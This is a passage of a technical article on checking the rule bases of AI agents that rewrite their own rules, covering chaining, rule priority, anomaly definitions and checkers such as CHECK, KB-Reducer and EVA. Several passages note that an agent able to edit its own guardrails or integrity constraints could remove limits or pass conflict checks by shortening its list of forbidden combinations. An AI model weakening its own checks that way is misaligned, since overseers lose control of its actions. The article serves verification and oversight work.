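# Verifying the rule bases of AI agents that rewrite their own rules

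## What is a rule base, and how does an agent change its own?

A rule base is a set of if-then rules from which a program draws conclusions or chooses actions. The rules may come from people, such as doctors, shop managers or engineers, and the program may have written some itself. Since 1982 researchers have built tools that search rule bases for faults, such as rules with contradictory results. Other methods test whether a rule-based system gives good answers. Most of these tools date from when people maintained the rules by hand, but some AI agents now add, rewrite and delete their own rules while in use. An agent is a program that works through a task by choosing one action after another, today usually with a large language model.

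### Facts, rules and chaining

The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent and the "then" part is its consequent. When everything in the antecedent holds, the rule can fire, meaning the program concludes the consequent or, if it is an action, carries it out. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the two main parts of MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. A knowledge base held the medical facts and rules, and an inference engine applied them to the patient. Because the rules were separate from the engine, the programmers could quickly show the physicians on the team what followed from the rules they had stated at the last meeting.

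Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call a fact a finding if it appears only in antecedents. No rule concludes a finding, so it has to come from outside the rule base. The findings for one case form an input set (called an "environment" in the older literature). Some input sets make no sense, so people declare certain combinations of facts or conclusions impermissible. Preece and colleagues give the example of a patient who is both male and pregnant. Experts have to supply these combinations because a program cannot work them out from the rules. Often, the experts notice that one is missing only when a check turns up an absurd case.

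W3C's *RIF Production Rule Dialect* (2012), a specification for exchanging rules between programs, contains two rules that an engine can link. The first makes a customer Gold once the year's purchases reach $5,000. The second gives a Gold customer an extra 10% off if the shopping cart is worth more than $1,000. Suppose a customer has bought $5,400 worth of goods this year and has $1,200 worth in the cart. An engine that uses forward chaining starts from these facts. The first rule matches and adds the fact that the customer is Gold. The second rule then matches too, and the customer gets the discount.

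Backward chaining starts from the goal, which here is to determine whether a customer gets the discount. The second rule grants it only to Gold customers, so establishing Gold status becomes the new goal. The first rule can establish that from the year's purchases. No rule concludes that figure, so the engine requests it. MYCIN mostly worked backward, which suits a program that has to question a busy physician, because it seeks only data relevant to its current goal.

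The difference between a conclusion and an action matters for checking. Preece and colleagues assume that inference is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from an input set still follows when someone adds more findings to it. Rules in the W3C format can break that assumption because an action may modify or retract a fact as well as assert one, so a fact that held at one step may not hold at the next.

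### Which rule goes first

Often several rules match at once. In the W3C specification, the engine works in a cycle. It finds every rule whose antecedent currently holds, picks one, carries out its consequent, and repeats with the changed facts until it reaches a state where it should stop. The matching rules form the "conflict set", and picking one is traditionally called conflict resolution. The name is a little misleading, since the rules need not contradict each other and are only candidates to run next.

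In another W3C example, the same rules and findings give different results depending on which rule runs first. One rule promotes a Silver customer to Gold if the cart is worth at least $2,000. Another takes 5% off the cart of any Silver or Gold customer. Suppose a Silver customer has a cart worth $2,000. If the promotion comes first, the customer gets both Gold status and the discount. If the discount comes first, the cart drops to $1,900, the promotion rule no longer matches, and the customer stays Silver.

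*The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey by Davis and King first published in 1977, lists five ways to choose which matching rule to run. An engine can follow a fixed order of the rules, or rank the facts and prefer the rule that matches the highest-ranked ones. It can also prefer the most specific rule, consult a network that records which rules take precedence over which, or favour the rule that fired most recently or mentions the newest fact. Real engines combine these methods. According to W3C's *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, the commercial engine ILOG JRules first removes any rule instance it has already executed on the same facts, then goes by a priority number, and breaks ties in favour of newer matches. CLIPS, a tool for writing rule-based programs, has seven strategies, and the *CLIPS User's Guide* says it is hard to call one of them best without considering the application.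 MYCIN generally ran every matching rule, because considering all the possibilities seemed more important in medicine than stopping at the first.

The text of the rules alone does not determine how the system behaves. Davis and King mention a family of psychological simulations by Allen Newell that included programs that differed only in the order of two rules but behaved very differently. Changing a rule's priority therefore changes the rule base, even if the wording of every rule stays the same.

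### Checking the rules and watching the agent

Verification tests whether a rule base has a precisely defined property, with a yes or no answer. For example, it can answer the question "Can any permissible input set make a customer both Silver and Gold?" Preece and colleagues look for anomalies, which are suspicious patterns that may or may not be errors. They say this search cannot replace testing with cases, but it makes testing more productive by removing many errors beforehand.

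Validation gathers evidence that the system's answers are good enough for its use. One test is whether an experienced shop manager would have given these customers the same discounts. A rule base can pass every logical check and still give bad answers, for instance because somebody typed 50% where the shop wanted 5%. Verification and validation test different things and need different evidence, although some authors count verification as part of validation.

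A static check analyses the rules without running the agent, and can in principle cover cases that have never come up. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the agent in operation and reacts when a stated property fails, for example by blocking a payment. It deals with the cases that occur, including those caused by the engine's choice of rule or by something outside the rule base. However, it reports a faulty rule only when the fault is about to take effect or already has.

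### Rules that act and rules that forbid

MYCIN's rules produced all of its advice. Many rules around present-day agents instead decide whether an action proposed by the language model may go ahead. A typical guardrail, from *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), stops any command that destroys files unless the target is a temporary file.

Bad working advice leads the agent to do the wrong thing, while a bad guardrail either blocks legitimate work or lets harm through. People may not notice the second guardrail failure for a long time, because nothing happens when the rule should have fired. Letting an agent edit its guardrails is also riskier than letting it edit only its working advice. Changes to the advice can make the agent worse at its job, but if it can also change its guardrails, it can remove the limit that was supposed to hold when the advice went wrong.

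Some instructions, such as "ask for confirmation before paying", both guide the agent and restrict it. If such an instruction is in the same list as the agent's practical tips, any process that edits the tips can edit it too.

### How rules change in use

A rule update is any addition, deletion, edit or change of priority that an agent makes to its own rules. Davis and King describe an early example, a program published by Don Waterman in 1974 that adds single-digit numbers. It begins with five rules and finds the answer by counting, storing intermediate and final results as new rules. After working out 4 + 2, it has seven more rules and can give the answer in one step the next time. The program puts new rules at the front of the list because some of them would have no effect further down. These updates are safe because each records the result of a correct calculation, and sums do not change.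 Rules that an agent draws from experience are not guaranteed to be correct or to stay correct.

One way to get rules from experience is to learn them from labelled cases. In inductive logic programming, a family of methods that Ma and colleagues use, the learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples and negative examples. It searches for a set of rules H such that B and H together imply every positive example and none of the negative ones:

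B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e.

Suppose the positive examples are sessions that people labelled unsafe, such as one where an agent deleted a user's security keys, and the negative examples are safe sessions, such as one where it deleted temporary files. A rule against all deletions would cover both sessions. Adding "unless the file is temporary" excludes the safe one. The definition only requires a rule to fit the given examples, so a learned rule can match every label and still misclassify a new session.

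Guardrails can also change in response to users' feedback. Agents often ask the user to approve a borderline action, and each approval or refusal is in effect a label. AutoSpec uses these labels to revise guardrails that experts wrote. Ma and colleagues argue that this is necessary because the rules stay fixed while the agent gets new models, tools and prompts, so a rule that was suitable at release gradually starts to block harmless work or miss new hazards. People still judge the individual cases, though nobody writes the new rule by hand.

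In the third way, a language model makes the judgement, and it keeps and edits a list of lessons. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the operations in detail for a method called KnowSelf. The agent works in either ALFWorld, a simulated household where it has to find, clean or heat objects, or WebShop, a simulated online shop. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicts the next action in recorded tasks, and each wrong prediction is paired with the right action, which gives 36 pairs for ALFWorld and 20 for WebShop. The model then compares the two actions in each pair and calls a small program, the rule manager, to write a new rule or update an old one. Each rule is an English sentence that gives a situation and then an action.

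In a further pass, the model tidies the list and can now update and delete rules. It has no separate merge operation, so it merges two rules by rewriting one to cover both and deleting the other. The list may hold at most 24 rules for ALFWorld, where building it cost $3.64, and 10 for WebShop, where building it cost $2.85. The instructions also tell the model to describe whether existing rules conflict or need updating, but its answer is an opinion, not the result of a logical check.

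Duplicate rules can easily survive such a procedure. KnowSelf takes its method from *AutoManual* (2024), which reports that a finished manual contained two needlessly separate rules for the same type of task. Both were "Success Process" rules, which record how a task went right, and KnowSelf's instructions forbid merging two "Success Process" rules.

However, a KnowSelf agent does not change its rules in use. GPT-4o builds the list of rules offline, before the agent that will rely on it is trained. Once the agent is at work, another model, DeepSeek-V3, selects the most relevant rule whenever the agent calls for help, but nothing edits the list. The agent therefore does not qualify as self-evolving under the three conditions in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026): some signal of success steers the changes, the changes last beyond the current session,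 and the agent itself decides when to change and what.

Several systems from 2026 apply the same operations while the agent works. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the agent can create, update and delete stored notes on how to behave, but it cannot change its basic instructions. The surrounding software applies each edit between turns, records what prompted it, and keeps earlier versions so that someone can restore them. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent can write a rule after a failure and use it provisionally on the next turn, while a program outside its control determines whether the rule is kept. Both designs leave the language model's weights fixed and change only the text around the model, so people can at least read every update.

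Other agents keep a "playbook" of tips. *AgentStream* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one playbook editor, ACE, which may only add entries and should avoid repeating existing advice. The editor in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) can also update and remove tips, and its instructions tell it to prefer one update that merges related details over several overlapping additions. In both cases, the model that writes the entries also has to spot the overlap.

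*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) reports experiments that give reason to doubt that model's judgement. In one ALFWorld setting, a self-written playbook raised the agent's success rate from 74.9% to 97.5%. Other playbooks left the agent scoring more than five percentage points lower than it did with no playbook. The researchers chose that margin because repeated evaluations of the same playbook differed by up to five points. Even with the same model and the same kind of task, whether a playbook helped or harmed depended on the run that produced it. The researchers then tried to repair harmful playbooks by keeping only the lessons the agent had tagged as most helpful. In three of the four settings where the first playbook did harm, the shortened one still did harm.

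### The refund agent

The checks that follow use a small example of an agent that handles returned goods for a shop. The agent has four rules, in which the arrow means "then" and ∧ means "and".

- R1: damaged → faulty
- R2: faulty → refund
- R3: damaged ∧ receipt → refund
- R4: final_sale → no_refund

The findings are "damaged", "receipt" (the customer has one) and "final_sale" (the shop sold the item as non-returnable). The shop has declared the set {refund, no_refund} impermissible, since the agent cannot both grant and refuse the same refund.

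Somebody at the shop can check these four rules before the agent goes into service. After handling a few hundred returns, the agent writes a fifth rule or rewords one of the four, and the rule base in use is no longer the one that passed the check. Davis and King suggested in 1977 that a program could check newly added rules automatically, perhaps while it was otherwise idle, but they were thinking mainly of human experts who teach a system one rule at a time. When an agent edits its own rules, it is unclear how much of the earlier result still holds and whether the check can keep up.

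## What counts as redundancy, subsumption or conflict?

The refund agent's four rules already contain two kinds of fault. R3 makes no difference, because R1 and R2 grant a refund for any damaged item, with or without a receipt. A damaged item from a final sale gets both a refund, through R1 and R2, and a refusal, through R4. A program can look for such faults only if somebody has defined them exactly. Early checking tools used the same words for different things, so Preece and colleagues restated the faults in terms of logic.

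### The definitions

Let K be the rule base and E a permissible input set. The notation K ∪ E ⊢ q means that q follows from the rules and inputs together, and K − {r} is the rule base without rule r. Final conclusions are the ones the system exists to deliver. The refund agent has two, refund and no_refund, while "faulty" is an intermediate conclusion.

| Anomaly | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
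| Redundant rule | K − {r} ⊢ r, so the rule follows from the others | R3, given R1 and R2 |
| Subsumed rule | A → c, beside a rule B → d, if some substitution σ makes c = dσ and A ⊢ Bσ | damaged ∧ receipt → refund, beside damaged → refund |
| Duplicate rule | Same consequent and same conditions, in any order | receipt ∧ damaged → refund, beside R3 |
| Unfireable rule | K ∪ E ⊢ the whole antecedent for no permissible E | opened ∧ unopened → inspect, if {opened, unopened} is impermissible |
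| Unusable consequent | No antecedent contains it, and it is not a declared final conclusion | faulty → refnd |
| Conflict | For some permissible E, K ∪ E ⊢ every member of an impermissible set | damaged and final_sale lead to refund and no_refund |
| Circularity | Rules form a ring in which each consequent is a condition of the next rule, and every condition can be met | faulty → refund with refund → faulty |
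| Deficiency: missing rule | For some permissible E, no final conclusion follows | An undamaged item from an ordinary sale |
| Deficiency: missing value | No rule covers a value that an attribute can take | Rules set a return fee for small and large items, but not for medium ones |

The substitution σ in the definition of subsumption matters when rules contain variables. PROFESSOR(x) → FACULTY(x) applies to any x, and the substitution {Marvin/x} replaces x with Marvin. The rule PROFESSOR(Marvin) ∧ TENURED(Marvin) → FACULTY(Marvin) then has the same consequent and an extra condition, so the general rule subsumes it. Without variables, we only need to check whether one rule's antecedent contains all of the other's. Every subsumed rule is redundant, but some redundant rules are not subsumed. For example, R3 is redundant only because R1 and R2 form a chain, and neither R1 nor R2 subsumes it.

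Preece and colleagues also define redundancy more broadly, so that something is redundant if removing it changes no final conclusion for any permissible input set. An unfireable rule meets this definition, although it does not follow from the other rules. A rule that does follow from the others still follows from them after more rules are added, but an unfireable rule may become useful. For example, if a shop has no way to establish that a product has been recalled, its rule for refunding recalled goods has no effect until someone adds a rule that concludes "recalled".

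Deficiency is harder to define. Read literally, the 1992 definition makes nearly every rule base deficient, because the empty input set is permissible and usually leads to no conclusion. The examples in the paper avoid this by giving every finding a value, true or false. Preece's later survey, *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, changed the definition so that a rule base is deficient if it fails to reach a conclusion that it should reach. This is closer to what people mean by a gap, but applying it requires knowing what the rule base should conclude. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* (Zhang and Luqi, 1999) starts from a list of relevant queries and defines a rule base as complete if it yields a definite yes or no to each. The refund agent fails this test when a customer returns an undamaged item from an ordinary sale, since it can establish neither that a refund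 is due nor that it is not.

### Why an anomaly may not be an error

The shop could delete R3 without changing the outcome of any return. But whoever wrote R3 evidently thought the receipt mattered, and under the current rules it doesn't. Perhaps R2 was supposed to require a receipt too, and the agent has been refunding goods that customers bought elsewhere. Preece and colleagues describe the general case, in which L1 ∧ L2 → M is redundant beside L1 → M, but the real mistake may be that the shorter rule is missing a condition, L3. If R2 does lack a condition, a program that deleted R3 as redundant would remove the only trace of the error.

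An anomaly is treated as a symptom of a probable error, and the designer decides whether it is one. Paschke's *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies* also distinguishes errors, which directly affect how the rule base operates, from anomalies, which may turn out to be harmless.

R3 might also be a deliberate shortcut that saves the engine a step. Shortcuts are harmless until someone edits the rules they bypass. Suppose the shop decides that an employee must inspect damaged goods, and changes R1 to damaged ∧ inspected → faulty. Under R3, the shop still pays anyone with a receipt, whether or not an employee has inspected the goods. The designer may want to keep the shortcut but has to know that it is there.

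Subsumed rules can also be deliberate. In some systems the engine tries the specific rule first and falls back on the general one as a default. Preece and colleagues think a checker should report the pair anyway, because the arrangement depends on the engine's rule order, and another engine may use a different one.

In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe developed the first checker, which examined the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on cancer treatment. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* notes that an expert may deliberately write a restrictive rule alongside a general one to add a little weight to the same conclusion. But when rules carry weights, an accidental duplicate makes the system count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

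Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only one of their types of inconsistency that is guaranteed to be a true error, but the error may not be in the rules. In one of Preece's examples, a teaching assistant counts as staff, an enrolled teaching assistant also counts as a student, and the set {staff, student} is declared impermissible. These rules meet the definition of conflict, but at a university where people can be both, the error is in declaring the set impermissible.

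### What people have to declare

A program can recognise plain negation unaided, since {L, ¬L} is impermissible for every L. But the rules p → q and p → ¬q are logically consistent, because both are true whenever p is false. Zhang and Luqi point out that the contradiction appears only when the fact p is added. They call a knowledge base temporarily consistent if it is free of contradiction only because some legitimate fact is absent. The refund agent is temporarily consistent until somebody returns a damaged item from a final sale. Before then, a check against only the facts present would find no conflict, so the definition of conflict has to cover every permissible input set.

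Beyond plain negation, a program can find only the conflicts that people have prepared it to find. It treats "refund" and "no_refund" as unrelated names unless it is told that they exclude each other. EVA, a checking tool that Lockheed developed from 1986, therefore had two versions of its conflict check. The basic version could detect that the rules allow both MALE(x) and ¬MALE(x). The extended version could detect MALE(x) together with PREGNANT(x), but only if the two had been declared incompatible.

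Synonyms cause similar trouble. Zhang and Luqi distinguish a fact and its negation from two facts that exclude each other, such as animal(sea_cucumber) and vegetable(sea_cucumber). They also describe a third kind of clash, between a fact and the negation of its synonym, such as expensive(x) and ¬high_priced(x). People must declare the exclusions and synonyms and update them as the rule base changes. Zhang and Luqi advise avoiding synonyms where possible, but this is hard to enforce on an agent that writes its own rules. If the refund agent adds a rule that concludes "reimburse", no checker will detect a clash with no_refund until someone declares how the two are related.

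Declarations also prevent false alarms. A checker that expects a rule for every combination of values will report missing rules for pregnant men or, in an example from Suwa and colleagues, alcoholic infants. *Semantic DMN* (Calvanese, Montali and colleagues, 2018) treats this kind of background knowledge as part of the rule base. Its example is a decision table, with one rule per row, for admitting cargo ships to a Dutch port. No row covers a ship 200 metres long with a draught of 14 metres, but none is needed, because none of the eight ship types in the background data has those dimensions.

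A wrong declaration can also hide a real fault. If someone declares {damaged, final_sale} impermissible, the conflict in the refund rules disappears from the checker's report, even though customers still return damaged goods from final sales. For rule bases that change while in use, Paschke recommends integrity constraints, which are conditions that every updated version must satisfy, and sums up their purpose as "Are we keeping the product right?" They can serve that purpose only if the agent cannot edit them, because an agent that controls its list of impermissible sets can pass the conflict check by shortening the list.

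### When order, exceptions and side effects matter

The definitions so far assume that rules only add conclusions and that their order does not matter. Neither assumption holds in many real engines. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, studied a 104-rule CLIPS prototype that diagnosed faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring backpack. They gave it a case in which one of the two control units was broken in both its primary and its backup mode. When the testing rules came before the recovery rules in the file, the program suspected the unit, tested it and found it faulty. When the recovery rules came first, the program suspected the unit but never tested it, and declared it fault-free. Only the order of the rules had changed, and the CLIPS documentation does not guarantee any order in such cases.

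An exact logical account of such a language would have to model how the engine picks its next rule. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989), in *Formal verification of AI software*, introduced approximate semantics as a substitute for an exact account, which they called "a hopeless task" (quoted in Zhang and Luqi). Zhang and Luqi develop a version for anomalies. They treat each rule as a logical implication and ignore the order in which rules fire. The engine keeps its current facts in working memory. A negated condition holds if the fact is absent from working memory, and a negated conclusion removes the fact.

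Treating a rule base as a logical theory can produce false alarms, and Zhang and Luqi warn that it may be too conservative. For example, the W3C rule that promotes a Silver customer to Gold, read as an implication, makes the customer both at once, which the shop would surely declare impermissible. Zhang and Luqi classify this pattern, in which a rule's conclusion excludes one of its own conditions, as an inconsistency. But there is no inconsistency if the engine deletes "Silver" when it adds "Gold".

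Conflict needs a different definition here, and Rushby and Crow provide the means for one. What they call weak verification establishes properties that hold whichever rule the engine picks. Let W be the contents of working memory, W₀ its initial contents, and I(W) the statement that W contains no impermissible set. Two things need proof:

I(W₀), and for every rule k that can fire in W: if I(W), then I(the result of firing k in W).

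If both hold, no sequence of firings can reach an impermissible combination. The promotion passes because each firing removes one status as it adds the other. The proof also covers firing orders that the real engine would never choose, so it can fail for a safe system.

Priorities can remove a conflict. In ONCOCIN, rules 76 and 80 both match a patient with normal blood counts in a first treatment cycle after significant radiation, and they give different doses of the same drug. Suwa and colleagues do not count this as a conflict, because rule 76 is a default that the engine tries only after all the normal rules have failed. Rules 69 and 600 also give different doses, but neither is a default, so they do conflict. Decision tables make such arrangements explicit through a "hit policy", which states whether several rows may match the same case and, if so, how to combine their results. *Semantics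 and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) counts overlapping rows as a fault only if they contradict the declared policy.

A priority can sometimes be rewritten as an exception. Given the rules C → D and C ∧ E → F, with the second ranked higher, Rushby and Crow add the condition ¬E to the first so that they can drop the ranking. If the shop ranks R4 above both R2 and R3, each of those two rules in effect gains the condition ¬final_sale and no longer conflicts with R4. An agent that changes one priority number can therefore alter the effective antecedents of several rules without editing their text.

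Some of the definitions hold whatever the engine does. A misspelled consequent is still unusable, and a rule that requires a fact to be both present and absent is still unfireable. A ring of rules is still circular, though many engines avoid getting stuck in it by never running the same rule twice on the same facts. But priorities create dead rules that the table's definition misses. If an engine stops at the first rule that succeeds, a specific rule placed below a general one never runs, even though its antecedent can be true. Preece concluded that the logical reading of the more procedural rule languages is too approximate for anomaly detection to be very effective.

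Exceptions cause the most trouble for redundancy that depends on a chain of rules. Suppose the shop changes R2 to faulty ∧ ¬fraud → refund, at a time when nothing can establish fraud. R3 is still redundant in practice, because every damaged item already qualifies for a refund through R1 and R2. Then the agent adds repeat_claim → fraud. A customer with a damaged item, a receipt and a history of claims now qualifies for a refund only through R3. R3 is therefore no longer redundant, even though adding the new rule did not change R1, R2 or R3.

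Logicians who work on rules with exceptions have a stricter standard for this situation. Two sets of rules are equivalent if they give the same results, and strongly equivalent if they still do so whatever further rules are added to both. Lin and Chen (2011) show in *Discovering Classes of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs* that a rule is strongly equivalent to no rule at all exactly when its consequent is already among its conditions or it requires the same fact to be both present and absent. Such a rule can be deleted whatever else the rule base contains or later acquires.

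## How does a program find these faults?

Applying the definitions of a fault directly would mean trying every permissible input set. The refund agent has three findings, each true or false, so eight cases cover every input it can receive. With 49 such findings there would be 2⁴⁹ cases, or about 563 trillion. Checking programs avoid this by working on the rules themselves. The earliest compared two rules at a time, which is fast but misses any fault that runs through a chain of rules. Later programs trace each conclusion back to the findings, which catches the faults in chains but can take a very long time.

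### Comparing two rules at a time

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the Rule Checker Program that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote for ONCOCIN. The program first groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one chemotherapy. For each group, it lists every combination of values for the parameters in the rules' conditions and works out which rules fire for each combination. Two rules that fire together are in conflict if they give different results and redundant if they give the same result. If no rule fires for a combination, a rule may be missing.

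Their example is a group of seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan. The rules' conditions depend on three parameters: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for a full dose, whether this is the first treatment cycle, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. Each has two values that matter, which makes eight combinations. In one of them, rules 667 and 67 both fire and give the same dose. In two others, both for patients with poor blood counts who are past the first cycle after radiation, no rule fires. For each gap, the program writes a rule in English and leaves the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

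Comparing every pair among n rules takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a group of 100 rules needs 4,950. Searching for missing rules takes far more computation, because p parameters with m values each have mᵖ combinations. ONCOCIN's contexts kept the groups small, but Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules concluded values for the same parameter. In each, nearly all the rules would have ended up in one group.

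CHECK, which Lockheed built in 1985 for its own expert systems, compares every pair of rules without using contexts. It records the results in three tables. The "if-if" table compares the antecedents of each pair and notes whether they are the same, different or conflicting, or whether one is a subset of the other. The "then-then" table does the same for the consequents. The "then-if" table shows where the consequent of one rule appears in the antecedent of another.

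CHECK finds most faults by combining the first two tables. Two rules are duplicates if both tables have "same" for them. If the "then-then" table has "same" but the "if-if" table marks one antecedent as a subset of the other, CHECK reports subsumption. To find circular rules, CHECK treats each entry in the "then-if" table as an arrow from one rule to the next and looks for a path that returns to its start. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) lists further checks for gaps, such as values that no rule mentions and conclusions that nothing uses.

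CHECK needs six comparisons for the refund agent's four rules. It recognises only plain negation as a clash. The table below also counts "refund" and "no_refund" as incompatible, which CHECK would not do.

| Pair | Antecedents | Consequents |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | Different | Different |
| R1 and R3 | R1's is a subset of R3's | Different |
| R1 and R4 | Different | Different |
| R2 and R3 | Different | Same |
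| R2 and R4 | Different | Incompatible |
| R3 and R4 | Different | Incompatible |

CHECK counts none of these pairs as a fault. R2 and R3 have the same consequent, but neither antecedent contains the other. R4 clashes with two rules but shares no condition with them, and by Preece and colleagues' account CHECK reports a conflict only when the antecedents are identical. (In their worked example, a pair also counts as a conflict when one antecedent contains the other.) CHECK's third table records that R1 leads to R2, the link that makes R3 redundant, but CHECK uses that table only to look for loops.

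The Rule Checker Program does no better with these rules, because "refund" and "no_refund" are separate conclusions in separate groups. It would do better if the shop wrote the consequents with a single parameter, "refund", that takes the values yes and no. R2, R3 and R4 would then be in the same group, and the program would detect that a damaged item with a receipt from a final sale gets both answers.

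It would still be misleading about R3. The combinations would include an item that is damaged but not faulty, for which R3 would be the only rule that grants a refund. No such item exists, since R1 makes every damaged item faulty. But R1 is in a different group from R3 because it concludes "faulty", so the program never checks the two together.

Programs still use pairwise checks because they are fast and easy to explain. Red Hat's *Real-time verification and validation of guided decision tables* describes them for a commercial rule editor, where conditions can be numerical ranges. If one rule applies to people over 10 and another with the same consequence applies to people over 20, the editor reports subsumption, because the first rule already covers everyone over 20.

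### Tracing conclusions back to findings

To detect faults in chains, a program has to work out which findings each conclusion ultimately rests on. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, does this for the whole rule base by giving each conclusion a label that lists the smallest sets of findings from which it follows. In *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, Ginsberg (1988) took the idea from Johan de Kleer's work on programs that track the assumptions behind their conclusions.

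KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. A rule whose antecedent contains only findings is at level 0, and any other rule is one level above the highest-level rule it depends on. The program then processes the rules from level 0 upwards, so the labels of a rule's conditions are all complete before it reaches that rule. If L(x) is the label of x, the calculation is as follows.

- For a finding f, L(f) = {{f}}.
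- For a rule r with the antecedent a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₖ, L(r) = min {E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₖ : each Eᵢ is in L(aᵢ)}.
- For a conclusion c, L(c) = min of all the sets in L(r), for every rule r that concludes c.

The program picks one input set for each condition of a rule, merges them, and repeats this for every possible choice. It throws out impermissible sets. The operation "min" then removes any set that contains another set on the list, because the extra findings are unnecessary.

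For the refund agent, R1, R3 and R4 are at level 0 and R2 is at level 1.

| Rule | Input sets that make it fire | Label of its consequent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | {damaged} | faulty: {damaged} |
| R3 | {damaged, receipt} | refund: {damaged, receipt} |
| R4 | {final_sale} | no_refund: {final_sale} |
| R2 | {damaged} | refund: {damaged} |

In the last step, R2 adds {damaged} to the label of "refund". The set {damaged, receipt} contains it, so KB-Reducer deletes the larger set.

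KB-Reducer can now use the labels to find redundant rules, because it records which rules contributed each input set. A rule is needed if it is the only source of some set in some label, and the program reports all other rules as redundant. R1 is the only source of {damaged} for "faulty", R2 is the only source of {damaged} for "refund", and R4 is the only source of {final_sale}. R3's only contribution has disappeared, so R3 is redundant.

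KB-Reducer finds conflicts by comparing the labels of conclusions that people have declared incompatible. It takes an input set from each label and merges them. If the merged set is permissible, the rules conflict, because that set leads to both conclusions. Here the merged set is {damaged, final_sale}, which yields both refund and no_refund.

KB-Reducer makes this comparison every time it updates a label, so it reports some conflicts early, with more conditions than they need. It would report {damaged, receipt, final_sale} right after processing R4, because only R3 has contributed to "refund" by then. Someone who fixed R3 and read no further would leave the main conflict in place, since R1 and R2 grant the refund even without a receipt.

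Williamson and Dahl, in *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, describe KB-Reducer3, a later version from Boeing that separately reports cases in which an input set for one conclusion already contains an input set for the other. In their experience, these cases tend to be the most serious. Every time the first conclusion follows from that set, so does its opposite. In the refund agent, by contrast, the two conclusions clash only when two unrelated circumstances coincide.

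KB-Reducer3 also handles rules that contain equations. In an example simplified from the KB-Reducer3 paper, p₁ leads to a = 1, p₂ leads to a = 2, and p₃ leads to b = 2. A further rule says that if q holds and a = b, then c = a. The program tries each pair of values. It discards the case where a = 1 and b = 2, because a = b is false. When a = 2 and b = 2, the equation is true, so c = 2 follows from {q, p₂, p₃}.

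The equations here were trivial, but no program can decide every question of this kind once rules combine first-order logic with arithmetic. So Williamson and Dahl used quick rules of thumb to judge whether an input set is possible and whether one set implies another. A wrong judgement can leave an impossible set in a label, and KB-Reducer3 may then report a conflict that can never happen. A wrong judgement can also cause it to miss a real redundancy.

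For rules without variables or arithmetic, KB-Reducer can in principle find every conflict and redundancy, though Ginsberg notes that any method with that guarantee is intractable in the worst case. Each finding can be present in an input set, negated in it, or absent, so n findings allow up to 3ⁿ sets. Ginsberg expected that real rule bases would rarely come close to that number. According to Preece and colleagues, somebody would have to write several million rules to reach the worst case with 25 findings. This argument assumes that people write the rules by hand, so it may not hold for an agent that writes its own.

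The program also does not check for missing rules. It cannot assign levels to rules that form a loop, so it reports the loop and stops until someone removes it. It also assumes that every rule whose antecedent holds will fire. If the shop gave R4 priority over the refund rules, the agent would refuse refunds on all final sales, but KB-Reducer would still report the conflict.

### Removing a rule and trying to prove it

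EVA, Lockheed's successor to CHECK, tests whether a rule is redundant by removing it from the rule base, assuming its antecedent, and trying to prove its consequent from the remaining rules. If the rule contains variables, EVA replaces them with invented names. To test the rule that every professor is a graduate, for instance, it assumes that some made-up person is a professor. If other rules say that professors have doctorates, that people with doctorates have bachelor's degrees, and that people with bachelor's degrees are graduates, the proof succeeds and the rule is redundant.

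To test R3, EVA removes it and assumes "damaged" and "receipt". R1 still gives "faulty" and R2 then gives "refund", so R3 is redundant. The other three rules are not. For example, if EVA removes R2 and assumes "faulty", it can no longer derive "refund", because the only other rule that grants a refund is R3, which requires "damaged" and "receipt".

EVA and KB-Reducer can disagree. Suppose R3 had no receipt condition and were just damaged → refund. EVA would still report only R3, because "faulty" does not imply "damaged" and so R2 doesn't follow from the other rules. KB-Reducer would report both R2 and R3, since each contributes {damaged} to the label of "refund" and neither is the only source. Both results are right. Nobody tells the agent directly that an item is faulty, so in practice it would give the same refunds without R2. But the shop can delete only one of the two rules, and a program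 that deleted every rule on KB-Reducer's list would end all refunds.

EVA finds conflicts by working backwards from each impermissible set that people have declared. It tries to prove all the members of the set at once, assuming that any finding it reaches is true. If the proof succeeds, the assumed findings are the input set that causes the conflict. To prove "refund", it goes from R2 to R1 and assumes "damaged". To prove "no_refund", it uses R4 and assumes "final_sale". This gives {damaged, final_sale}, the same set that the labels gave. EVA repeats the search for each declared set, whereas KB-Reducer finds all the conflicts in one pass.

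EVA can also use declared synonyms, so it could recognise a rule as redundant even if the agent had written "broken" where the other rules use "damaged". The published papers describe only one check for gaps, which looks for values that no rule covers. EVA could translate several rule languages into logic, but Preece notes that it captured only their declarative features, so it would miss a fault caused by the order of the rules.

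### Cheap checks first

COVER, which Preece and colleagues developed, combines the earlier methods and lets the user choose how thorough the check is. It has three tiers, and each takes more computation than the one before.

| Tier | What COVER does | What it finds | How the cost grows with n rules |
|---|---|---|---|
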